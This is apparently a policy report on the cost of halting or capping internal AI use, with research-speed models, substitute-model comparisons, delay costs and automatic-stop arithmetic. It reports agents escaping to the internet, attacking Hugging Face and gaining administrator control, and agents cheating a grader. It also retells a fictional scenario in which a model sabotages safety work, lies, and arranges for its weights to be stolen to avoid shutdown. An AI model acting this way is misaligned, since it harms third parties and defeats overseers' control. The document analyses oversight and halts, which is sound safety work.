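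Short rehearsals can miss rare tasks. A one-day test has only about a 1 in 30 chance of including a program that runs once a month. Twelve such tests on random days would have about a 33% chance of including it at least once (1 − (29/30)¹²). The developer should therefore deliberately run monthly and yearly tasks during a rehearsal.

### How exemptions weaken a halt

Each exemption protects a useful service but also leaves a capable model available for other work.

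| Exemption | How it weakens the halt | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Keeps the halted model loaded, with capacity that staff could use for research | Use an older model and limit its computing power |
| Security testing | Keeps agents with strong hacking skills running | Use a sealed environment, a separate monitor and an end date |
| Answering alarms | Gives agents wide access, and many ordinary tasks can pass as repairs | Let the model read records while a person enters every command |
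| Code review | A reviewer that suggests corrections can become a coding agent | Allow comments on urgent security fixes only |
| Finishing interrupted changes | Staff can keep adding work to the same task | List the changes in advance and allow 24 hours |

The computing limit for monitoring should depend on how much work remains. At OpenAI's 20% rate, the hypothetical cluster from earlier could run about 38,000 working instances, and monitoring them would take as much computing power as another 7,700. If a regulator exempted all of that monitoring capacity after nearly every agent had stopped, the developer could use it to run thousands of research agents. If 2,000 agents remained, their monitors should need about as much computing power as 400 instances. A developer whose remaining workloads need more monitoring would have to justify a higher limit with measurements.

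The risk also grows with the number of exemptions. If each of 50 exempted workloads has an independent 1% chance of misuse in a month, the chance of at least one case that month is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With five workloads, it is about 5%. To keep the number down, the order could end each exemption as soon as the workload's replacement passes a rehearsal.

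## How fast research continues on earlier or rival models

When OpenAI paused staff access to an experimental model for long-running tasks, the pause covered only that model, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. Staff who lose a model can go back to its predecessor, buy access to a rival's, or run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The halt then slows research only to the extent that the halted model is better than the best substitute.

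### The research speed multiplier

Suppose a project would take people 100 days without AI. A model can do a share f of the work, and does that share k times faster than people. The rest takes as long as before. The research speed multiplier is then:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a project would take people 100 days without AI, and a new model can do 80% of that work (f = 0.8) 10 times as fast as they can (k = 10). People take 20 days to do their part and the model takes 8, so the project takes 28 days and the overall speedup, S, is about 3.6. The model's predecessor can do the same tasks, but only 4 times as fast as people (k = 4). It takes 20 days to do its part, so the project takes 40 days and S is 2.5. If a halt forces staff back to the predecessor, they keep 28/40, or 70%, of the speed they had with the new model. With no model at all, they would keep 28%.

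The predecessor is 60% slower at its tasks, but the project loses only 30% of its speed because the people's work still takes 20 days. This relationship is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work with AI agents and gives the upper limit on the speedup as 1/(1 − f). With f = 0.8, even an infinitely fast model could speed up research only fivefold.

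But an older model probably can't do all the same tasks. If it can do only 60% of the work at k = 4, the project takes 40 + 15 = 55 days, and about half the speed remains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models how much an AI system gets done on the tasks it can do and what share of tasks it can do at all. Better technology improves both, so going back a generation worsens both. This makes the 55-day case more realistic than the 40-day one.

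The loss also grows as models take over more of the work. With f = 0.95 and the same values of k, the speedup is 6.9 with the new model and 3.5 with its predecessor, so switching to the predecessor cuts research speed by about half instead of 30%. All these inputs are illustrative. No developer has published f or k in this form.

### Experiments also need chips

The formula assumes that people and the model take turns, that the model's work is as good as theirs, and that staff would do the same tasks without it. Most importantly, it leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If the code for a test run takes three days on the available chips, it takes that long whether a person or the model wrote it.

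Redwood Research suggests a rough correction:

research speed = S^0.55 × C^0.45

C is the computing power available for experiments compared with before the halt. The table applies this to the example and keeps C at 1. It also includes a sibling model that is nearly as fast as the halted one.

| What staff use after the halt | S | Speed kept, labour only | Speed kept, with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
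| Near-equal sibling (f = 0.8, k = 9) | 3.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Predecessor, same tasks (f = 0.8, k = 4) | 2.5 | 70% | 82% |
| Predecessor, fewer tasks (f = 0.6, k = 4) | 1.8 | 51% | 69% |
| No AI | 1 | 28% | 50% |

If chips already limit research, fast agents speed it up less, so losing them slows it less. The exponents are a guess. Redwood considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for chips somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. People alone would keep 41% of the speed in the first case and 68% in the second. A halt may also free chips for experiments, and 20% more chips would make research about 9% faster than the table shows.

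The correction could also understate the loss, because a better model may choose better experiments and so learn the same thing with less computing power. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how much computing power a model's judgement saves. On its trend line, a 1.38-fold saving corresponds to 1.4 months of progress. If that trend is steady, a model four months older would need about 2.5 times as much computing power for the same result. This effect matters only where models choose the experiments, and at OpenAI and Anthropic people still make most of those choices.

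An older model might recover part of the gap by reasoning for longer. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5 achieved a 1.38-fold saving over its previous best setting when it reasoned more, at 53% higher total cost. But the test used only six tasks, and the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether computing power would hold back AI-driven research.

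### What trials and surveys have measured

The most careful evidence covers models that are now old. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI this time and new recruits 4% faster, but neither result clearly differs from zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The true speedup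 was therefore probably larger.

Surveys give higher figures. In 2025, engineers and researchers at Anthropic reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question's wording. The speed gain is larger because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip, such as building an interactive dashboard that would take days by hand but adds little to the project.

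METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

Evidence from system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, is thin. The cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 staff when it judged that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. The fourfold estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was based on a larger poll of 130 people.

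Redwood's own low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview is that staff would have to work 1.55 times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for having no AI. Even if a person would need four times as long to repeat last week's tasks without AI, having it may make them far less than four times as useful to the company, because some of those tasks were not worth doing by hand.

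Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, instead started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge. If coding took up a share β of their time before AI and their code output has grown M-fold, then in a standard economic model their research output has grown by:

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. The result changes little if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the model assumes. It depends more on how much a line of code is worth. AI tends to write longer code for the same function, and if its code were 1.83 times as long, U would fall to about 2. Kwa's final estimate is roughly 2.5, but some of his colleagues disagree.

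| Period or model | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | METR | Randomised trial, 16 developers | 19% more time with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |
| From August 2025 | METR | Randomised trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025 | METR | Randomised trial, 47 new developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Staff survey | 1.5 times as productive |
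| March 2025 | METR | Survey of 349 workers, looking back | 1.3 times the value |
| March 2026 | METR | Same survey and wording | 2 times the value |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Poll of 130 staff | 4 times the output |
| Mythos Preview | Redwood Research | Informed guess | 1.55 times the labour speed |
| April–June 2026 | Kwa | Model based on lines of code | About 2.5 times the research output per person |

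Kwa's data also allow a rough comparison of two generations of models. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when Anthropic probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times in early 2026, with Mythos Preview. Under the formula, these correspond to research gains of 1.6 and 2.4, so returning to the older models would keep about 66% of the labour speed, or 79% after Redwood's correction for experiments. The real loss could be smaller, because staff got better at directing agents between the two periods and would keep that skill. It could be larger if the older models had difficulty maintaining code that Mythos Preview had written.

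The effect on overall progress is more disputed. Redwood estimates that a fourfold labour gain makes AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and that doubling the pace takes a gain of about 5.3 times. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview estimates that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic observed, or about a 40-fold gain if that uplift was fourfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of the labour gain, a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast under Anthropic's estimate. Losing all AI help would then slow progress to 77% of its previous pace, compared with 57% under Redwood's estimate. Redwood finds Anthropic's figure hard to believe, and Anthropic has not published its method.

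### The distance to the next-best model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into a single score. The table gives scores, rounded to one decimal place, from an edition that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
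| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 156.1 | 153.4–164.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 155.3 | 152.4–163.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, open-weight) | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 149.9 | 147.3–157.3 |

If OpenAI had stopped using GPT-5.5 internally that month, its staff could have gone back to a model 2.1 points behind, or bought access to a Google or Anthropic model about as far behind. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of these models is uncertain. Anthropic gained 5.4 points between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but 0.9 between 4.6 and 4.7, so the loss from going back one model depends heavily on which model a developer has to stop using.

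Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months and 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months, so the lag in months depends a lot on how one measures it. In October, Epoch's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

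Other comparisons are more favourable to open models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove the rapid growth of Anthropic's business.

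For a halted developer, practical differences between the substitute models may matter more than a few points on a capability index. Staff already know the halted model's predecessor, and the company's tools work with it. A rival's model may be stronger, but using it means sending confidential code and research plans to a competitor, and the competitor can refuse to provide access. The developer can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission, run it on the chips freed by the halt, and fine-tune it on its own code.

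### Why a benchmark gap is not a gap in research speed

An ECI point does not correspond to any particular amount of research. A small difference in ability can have a large effect on long tasks, where one mistake may spoil the result. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent can't recover from an error. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of such tasks, while one at 97% finishes 54%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar decline in a benchmark of AI research engineering, where agents beat people on two-hour tasks but succeeded less often on eight-hour ones.

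Weaker models cannot do some tasks at all. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which a model must estimate a material's properties using a simulator that may be wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models succeeded only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models failed. Such a failure lowers both f and k in the formula.

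Weaker models also need more supervision. If checking the predecessor's work adds ten days to the 40-day project, staff keep 56% of their speed instead of 70%. But a large benchmark gap may slow research only slightly if the benchmark's harder questions have little to do with the company's work, or if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

A developer could measure the difference in research speed directly by randomly assigning teams to the new model or its predecessor for a month and comparing what they finish. METR has proposed a similar test for its survey, in which some respondents would lose their AI tools for a month. Comparing two models should be easier than running METR's trials, since nobody would have to work without AI.

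### Halting one model, a capability level or every developer

An order that covers only one model may barely slow research. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, describes it as not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. But thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* describes the two as comparable on many evaluations, with Opus 5 at half the price. If Anthropic had halted only Fable 5, most of its engineers could have switched to Opus 5 the same day.

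If an order halts all models above a capability level, including rivals' models and open-weight ones, staff have to use something clearly weaker. How much they lose depends on the level. In the example, a level that still allows the 55-day predecessor would leave about half the labour speed. The order also has to cover later open-weight releases. With a lag of four to eight months, an open-weight model as capable as the halted one could otherwise be free to download before a long halt ends.

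Even a strict halt at one developer does little to slow the industry as a whole. If three companies each do a third of the research and one falls to 70% of its speed, the total falls by 10%, compared with 30% if all three slow by that much. The drop may be smaller if customers, staff or investors move to the companies that carry on. When OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta, which was speeding up.

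If a halt covers every developer, researchers can't switch to rivals' newest models, though they can still use older models and published weights. Such a halt also requires international agreement and verification. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a July proposal for a "verified slowdown", in which the United States, China and other major powers would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The proposal concerns the pace of development in general, but partial limits on internal use, such as an inference cap, could be one way to carry it out.

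### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known description of a company returning to older models is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, an American company whose newest model, Agent-4, does most of its research by September 2027. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work and asks management to shelve it and bring back Agent-3. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

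The story then has two endings. In one, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which eventually leads to human extinction. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which half a million instances communicate. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies, and only then shut the model down. Older models such as Agent-3 take over the work.

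In the story, the team builds a replacement called Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain keeps about 29% of its former pace. By the formula, a 70-fold speedup is possible only if people do at most 1/70, or 1.4%, of the work. People alone would keep 1.4% of the speed, so the company cannot rely on its staff alone. It uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because unassisted researchers could not keep up. This lets a model suspected of sabotage help train its own replacement, and a real order against internal use would forbid it.

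OpenBrain loses its lead by making the switch. The US government then closes the projects of the five American companies trailing it and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 a new model, Safer-2, roughly matches what Agent-4 could do in October. The delay is about three months, but only because the government removes the domestic competition.

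These numbers are the writers' guesses, and the story is not evidence that a real company would vote to stop or that older models would be good enough to continue the work. *AI 2027* also states that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The story is more useful as a list of conditions that a successful stop depends on. AI Futures Project's sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes two of them: two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 prepares for a shutdown by letting Chinese hackers steal its weights. The president orders OpenBrain to end every running instance, while a rival's model stays on under strict controls. The order comes too late, because Agent-4 has already helped improve DeepCent's model, and the United States falls behind China within weeks.

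## What each day of delay costs when AI does the research

If a model makes research ten times as fast, stopping it a day late allows about as much extra research as people alone would do in ten days. The delay also gives a misbehaving agent another day to do damage. But a developer that stops the model too readily will often do so needlessly, because many alarms are false.

### Where the time goes

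Detection lasts from the start of a problem until an alert. Decision lasts until someone orders the stop. Execution lasts until the known copies produce no more output. Verification lasts until the developer has checked for copies or faults it missed. The table divides OpenAI's incidents into these stages. The dates in the first two rows come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

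| Incident | Detection | Decision | Execution | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over the package server, June | 1 day | 8 days | Less than a day | 2 days, but missed another way out |
| Agents reach the internet and attack Hugging Face, July | 11 days | Less than a day | 4 days | 6 days |
| Training run reaches the internet, September | 15 minutes | Most of 2.5 hours | The rest of the 2.5 hours | No published figure |

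Across the first two incidents, detection and decision took about 20 days in total, and execution and verification took about 12. A faster off switch would have shortened only the execution stage.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) focuses on detection, since OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. But in June the alert came within a day, and staff decided to let the test run. An internal team had first noticed the agents' messages in late May and, according to the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, chose not to stop the work or tell senior staff. The first partial stop came about 40 days after the team noticed the messages.

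Diario TI reports that a person began reviewing the September alert within three minutes. Nearly all the delay therefore came from confusion over whether to end the run, and then from ending it by hand.

### How much research a delay allows

The simplest measure multiplies the length of the delay, T, by the research speed multiplier, S:

research done = S × T

The result is the time people would need to do the same research without AI. The table uses S = 2.5, close to Kwa's estimate for research output per person at Anthropic, and a hypothetical S = 10. In the last column, S starts at 10 and doubles every 30 days.

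| Delay | Example | S = 2.5 | S = 10 | S = 10, doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | Control Room's maximum delay | 1.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2.5 hours | September alert to manual stop | 6 hours | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| 9 days | Start of containment to the last missed checkpoint, July | 23 days | 90 days | 100 days |
| 23 days | First alert to containment, June to July | 58 days | 230 days | 304 days |
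| 90 days | Hypothetical | 225 days | 2.5 years | 8.3 years |

If S starts at S₀ and doubles every D days, the research done during the delay is:

S₀ × (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

Growth in S adds almost nothing to the total for a delay of hours and about a third for a delay of 23 days. For a delay of 90 days, it more than triples the total.

These figures overstate what a delay adds, because research would continue during a halt. If staff could work at S = 4 with an older model, a 23-day delay would add (10 − 4) × 23 = 138 days of research, not 230. Most of the copies were also already off during the nine-day search. If the copies still running did 1% of the model's work, the search would have added about one day of human-paced research instead of 90. The delay in July probably added little research, since few staff used the main model involved. The same delay with a company's main coding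 model would add much more.

No developer has shown that its multiplier doubles every month, but use of a new model can grow that quickly. The software developer Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending stayed at roughly $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the rise began when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra. A fourfold rise in spending may produce a much smaller rise in speed, and a new model can cause a single jump with no further growth. S can keep doubling only if research keeps producing better models at an increasing rate.

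### The feedback argument

A better model speeds up the research that produces the next model. Suppose a company's research speed, S, starts at 10 times the human pace, and doubling it takes a year's worth of research at the human pace. The company finishes that research in 36.5 days. If each further doubling takes the same amount of research, the next takes about 18 days and the one after that about 9. An endless series of such doublings would take 73 days in total, but infinite speed is impossible, so some limit would have to end the series.

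However, later improvements are usually harder to find. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes 36.5 days and the pace of improvement is steady. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 55 days and the third 82, so progress slows. In this example, progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a more general version of this condition. They assume that the company has a fixed number of chips and that algorithms improve at this rate:

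dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. F is the research effort from combining computing power for experiments, K, with human and AI labour, L. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for further improvements. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers getting in each other's way or repeating each other's work.

Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A. If labour can easily replace experiments, progress accelerates when:

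φ + λ > 1

Whitfill and Wu think this condition could hold, but they describe the existing evidence as imperfect and mixed.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The main objection is that ideas need testing, and tests need scarce chips. If labour can't easily replace experiments, research effort reaches a ceiling however many AI researchers the company runs. One version of Whitfill and Wu's model makes this easy to see:

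F = 2KL / (K + L)

When K and L are both 1, F is 1. With K unchanged, ten times as much labour raises F only to 1.8, and infinite labour would raise it to 2. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ alone were greater than 1. But a fixed number of human researchers would then already be enough to keep progress accelerating, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

In an intermediate case, where labour can replace experiments but not easily, progress accelerates if φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of experiments in research effort. With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.45, the weight that Redwood Research guessed for chips, the total is about 0.89 and progress slows. If labour could easily replace experiments, the total would be φ + λ = 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

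Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, or how strongly companies shift from staff to chips when staff become relatively more expensive. A value above 1 means the two can readily replace each other, and a value near 0 means adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

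Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries during this period, and companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing power are good substitutes. But the newest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size cost more even though each calculation cost less. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

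The data are too weak to choose between these estimates. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if this ratio changed over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. That ratio is nine to one, compared with Whitfill and Wu's one to three. The two sources may define the categories differently, but a gap this large suggests that outsiders know little about how companies divide their computing power.

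Supporters of the feedback argument can reply that better researchers learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at making such predictions. If it becomes better, the shortage of chips will matter less.

However, some improvements may work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that past algorithmic progress was faster at large scale. Small tests could miss these improvements, and a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't fully use them. But researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because computing power was growing and they were looking for ways to use it. With fixed hardware, they might look for and find different methods.

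People can also limit the pace of research as long as there are tasks AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI takes over those tasks but deliberately leaves out limits on experiments. Even if AI took over every task, progress might still stall for lack of chips.

### Is progress already accelerating by itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if a company added no more staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and find that it requires:

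return to research × gain in research effort × gain in capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple each year, which gives a return of 1. The second factor is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third is the number of ECI points that models gain when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, which is about 6.5. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, each additional ECI point has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

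Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no proven benefit. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's poll suggested, the gain per point was:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

That is 9% per point. Staff would have had to become about 11 times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

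The 9% figure is probably too high, because the fourfold estimate came from staff judging their own productivity, and staff work is only one input to research. The comparison is also inexact, because the poll was about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises to ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, which would put the 9% above the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has risen sharply without a matching rise in progress, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

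In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the most recent points added much more than the early ones, the current figure could be closer to the threshold.

The developers' reports that AI is speeding up their work are compatible with this result. A company can become four times as fast once and then stay at that pace. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures show growing use of agents and higher output from staff, but they don't show how much each improvement in a model speeds up the next one. On the day OpenAI published its September figures on agent use, its chief scientist warned that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, The Next Web reports. That warning is a reason for caution even if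 progress is not accelerating by itself.

An acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that part free, the total cost would fall by half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect brief accelerations like this because AI is likely to help most with tasks that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster.

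Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8%. Both forecasts predate most of the growth in coding agents.

It is therefore reasonable to treat S as constant over a delay of days or weeks, unless staff have just received a much better model. Doing so for a delay of several months could produce a serious underestimate.

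### Damage before the stop

The research measure doesn't include what agents do to other people's systems. In July, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Damage of this kind doesn't grow steadily with time. Stopping the agents in the first hour on 11 July might have prevented most of the damage, which they had already done by 14 July. The next six days still mattered, because the agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

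Stopping the agents would have done the test very little harm. OpenAI found that most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They continued because they wrongly assumed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Days of attacks on Hugging Face therefore did not improve their scores.

### When an automatic stop is better than waiting

Automatic stops save the time a person needs to decide, but they also interrupt harmless work. As in the earlier rule for pausing, p is the probability that an alert is real and C the cost of a needless stop. The harm from waiting is now h, the damage per hour, times T, the hours a person takes to decide. Ignoring the few seconds needed to carry out the order, an automatic stop has the lower expected cost when:

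p × h × T > (1 − p) × C

Suppose 5% of alerts are real, a real incident causes $100,000 of damage an hour, and a false stop costs $10,000 in idle chips and lost work. The expected cost of stopping automatically is 0.95 × $10,000, or $9,500 per alert.

| Time for a person to decide | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $2,500 | Wait |
| 1.9 hours | $9,500 | Equal |
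| 2.5 hours | $12,500 | Stop automatically |
| 9 days | $1.08 million | Stop automatically |

With these numbers, waiting is better if staff meet OpenAI's 30-minute limit, but an automatic stop is better if they take as long as they did in September. If the damage were $1 million an hour, an automatic stop would be better even if staff took only 30 minutes.

Automatic stops are easier to justify for a single job than for the whole company, unless the possible harm is catastrophic. Judging by Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, stopping all its training, research and internal use for an hour would waste about $1.4 million in computing costs. If an alert has a 5% chance of being real and a decision takes 2.5 hours, a real incident would have to cause about $11 million of damage an hour to justify stopping everything automatically.

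The formula assumes that the person eventually makes the right decision. Automatic stops don't remove the risk of a wrong one, because a person who wrongly dismisses an alert can also wrongly restart a stopped job. But if nobody responds to the alert, an automatic stop keeps the job off until someone approves a restart, instead of leaving the agents running all night.

Better safeguards can make false alarms a larger share of a monitor's alerts. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Suppose 10,000 sessions include 100 real attacks, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless sessions. It will raise 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 48% of alerts will be real. If safeguards cut attacks 100-fold, to one, fewer than 1%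 of alerts will be real. The company will be much safer, but automatic stops will be harder to justify unless the monitor also becomes more accurate.

Outsiders can't calculate p for OpenAI's system without figures on its false alerts. They should also be careful about letting a developer choose h. The developer bears the losses from most false stops, while outsiders such as Hugging Face suffer much of the damage from late ones, so a developer that counts only its own losses will wait too long.

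## Capping internal inference instead of stopping it

If a regulator capped inference at 10% of former use, the hypothetical cluster that ran 46,000 instances could still run 4,600. Essential services could continue, so the regulator could impose a cap earlier than a halt and keep it in place longer. But research would slow by much less than 90%, and a fixed cap would allow more work every year as models became more efficient.

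### What a cap can count

| Form of cap | What someone measures, and where | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operations or tokens a day | Tokens in each internal request, at the inference engine; operations are about 2 × active parameters × tokens | Engines outside the register; a switch to a larger model (token cap) or a more efficient one (operations cap) |
| Share of the fleet | Chip-hours for internal jobs, in the cluster scheduler or the cloud bills | Growth of the fleet; engines that serve staff and customers together |
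| Concurrent agents | Open sessions, in the agent register | How fast each agent works; unregistered sub-agents; programs that call the model without an agent |
| AI research only | The purpose of each request, in logs that auditors sort | Research under another label; general engineering that also helps research |

Developers will adapt to whatever unit the cap uses. At 50 tokens a second, 46,000 instances generate about 200 billion tokens a day, so a 10% cap would allow 20 billion. If staff moved from a model with 100 billion active parameters to one with 400 billion, a token cap would let them use four times as many operations. An operations cap would prevent that, but staff could still get 80 billion tokens a day by switching to a distilled model with 25 billion active parameters. An operations cap is probably the better choice, since the smaller model is usually weaker. Either cap has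 to count the tokens agents read as well as those they write.

Capping the number of agents is a poor way to control research, because an agent that writes 500 tokens a second counts the same as one that writes 50. The cap makes more sense if the concern is how many agents people can supervise at once.

The length of the accounting period matters too. With a yearly allowance of 10%, a developer could run every instance at full speed for 36 days and then stop. A daily limit rules out such bursts.

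The rule must also specify whether attempts during reinforcement learning (RL) count toward the cap. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes inference that serves a request from inference during training. The same completed task can both serve a request and train the model, so exempting training would make the cap easy to avoid. Counting RL attempts would restrict training as well.

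### Why research slows less than inference

A company that has to cut agents will cut the least useful ones first. The remaining agents also compete less for chips to run their experiments. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered what would happen if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee. They expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold back progress despite 900 times as much labour.

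Some steps also have to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and then test improvements, probably over several rounds.

A simple formula describes these diminishing returns:

research speed = (AI labour)^λ

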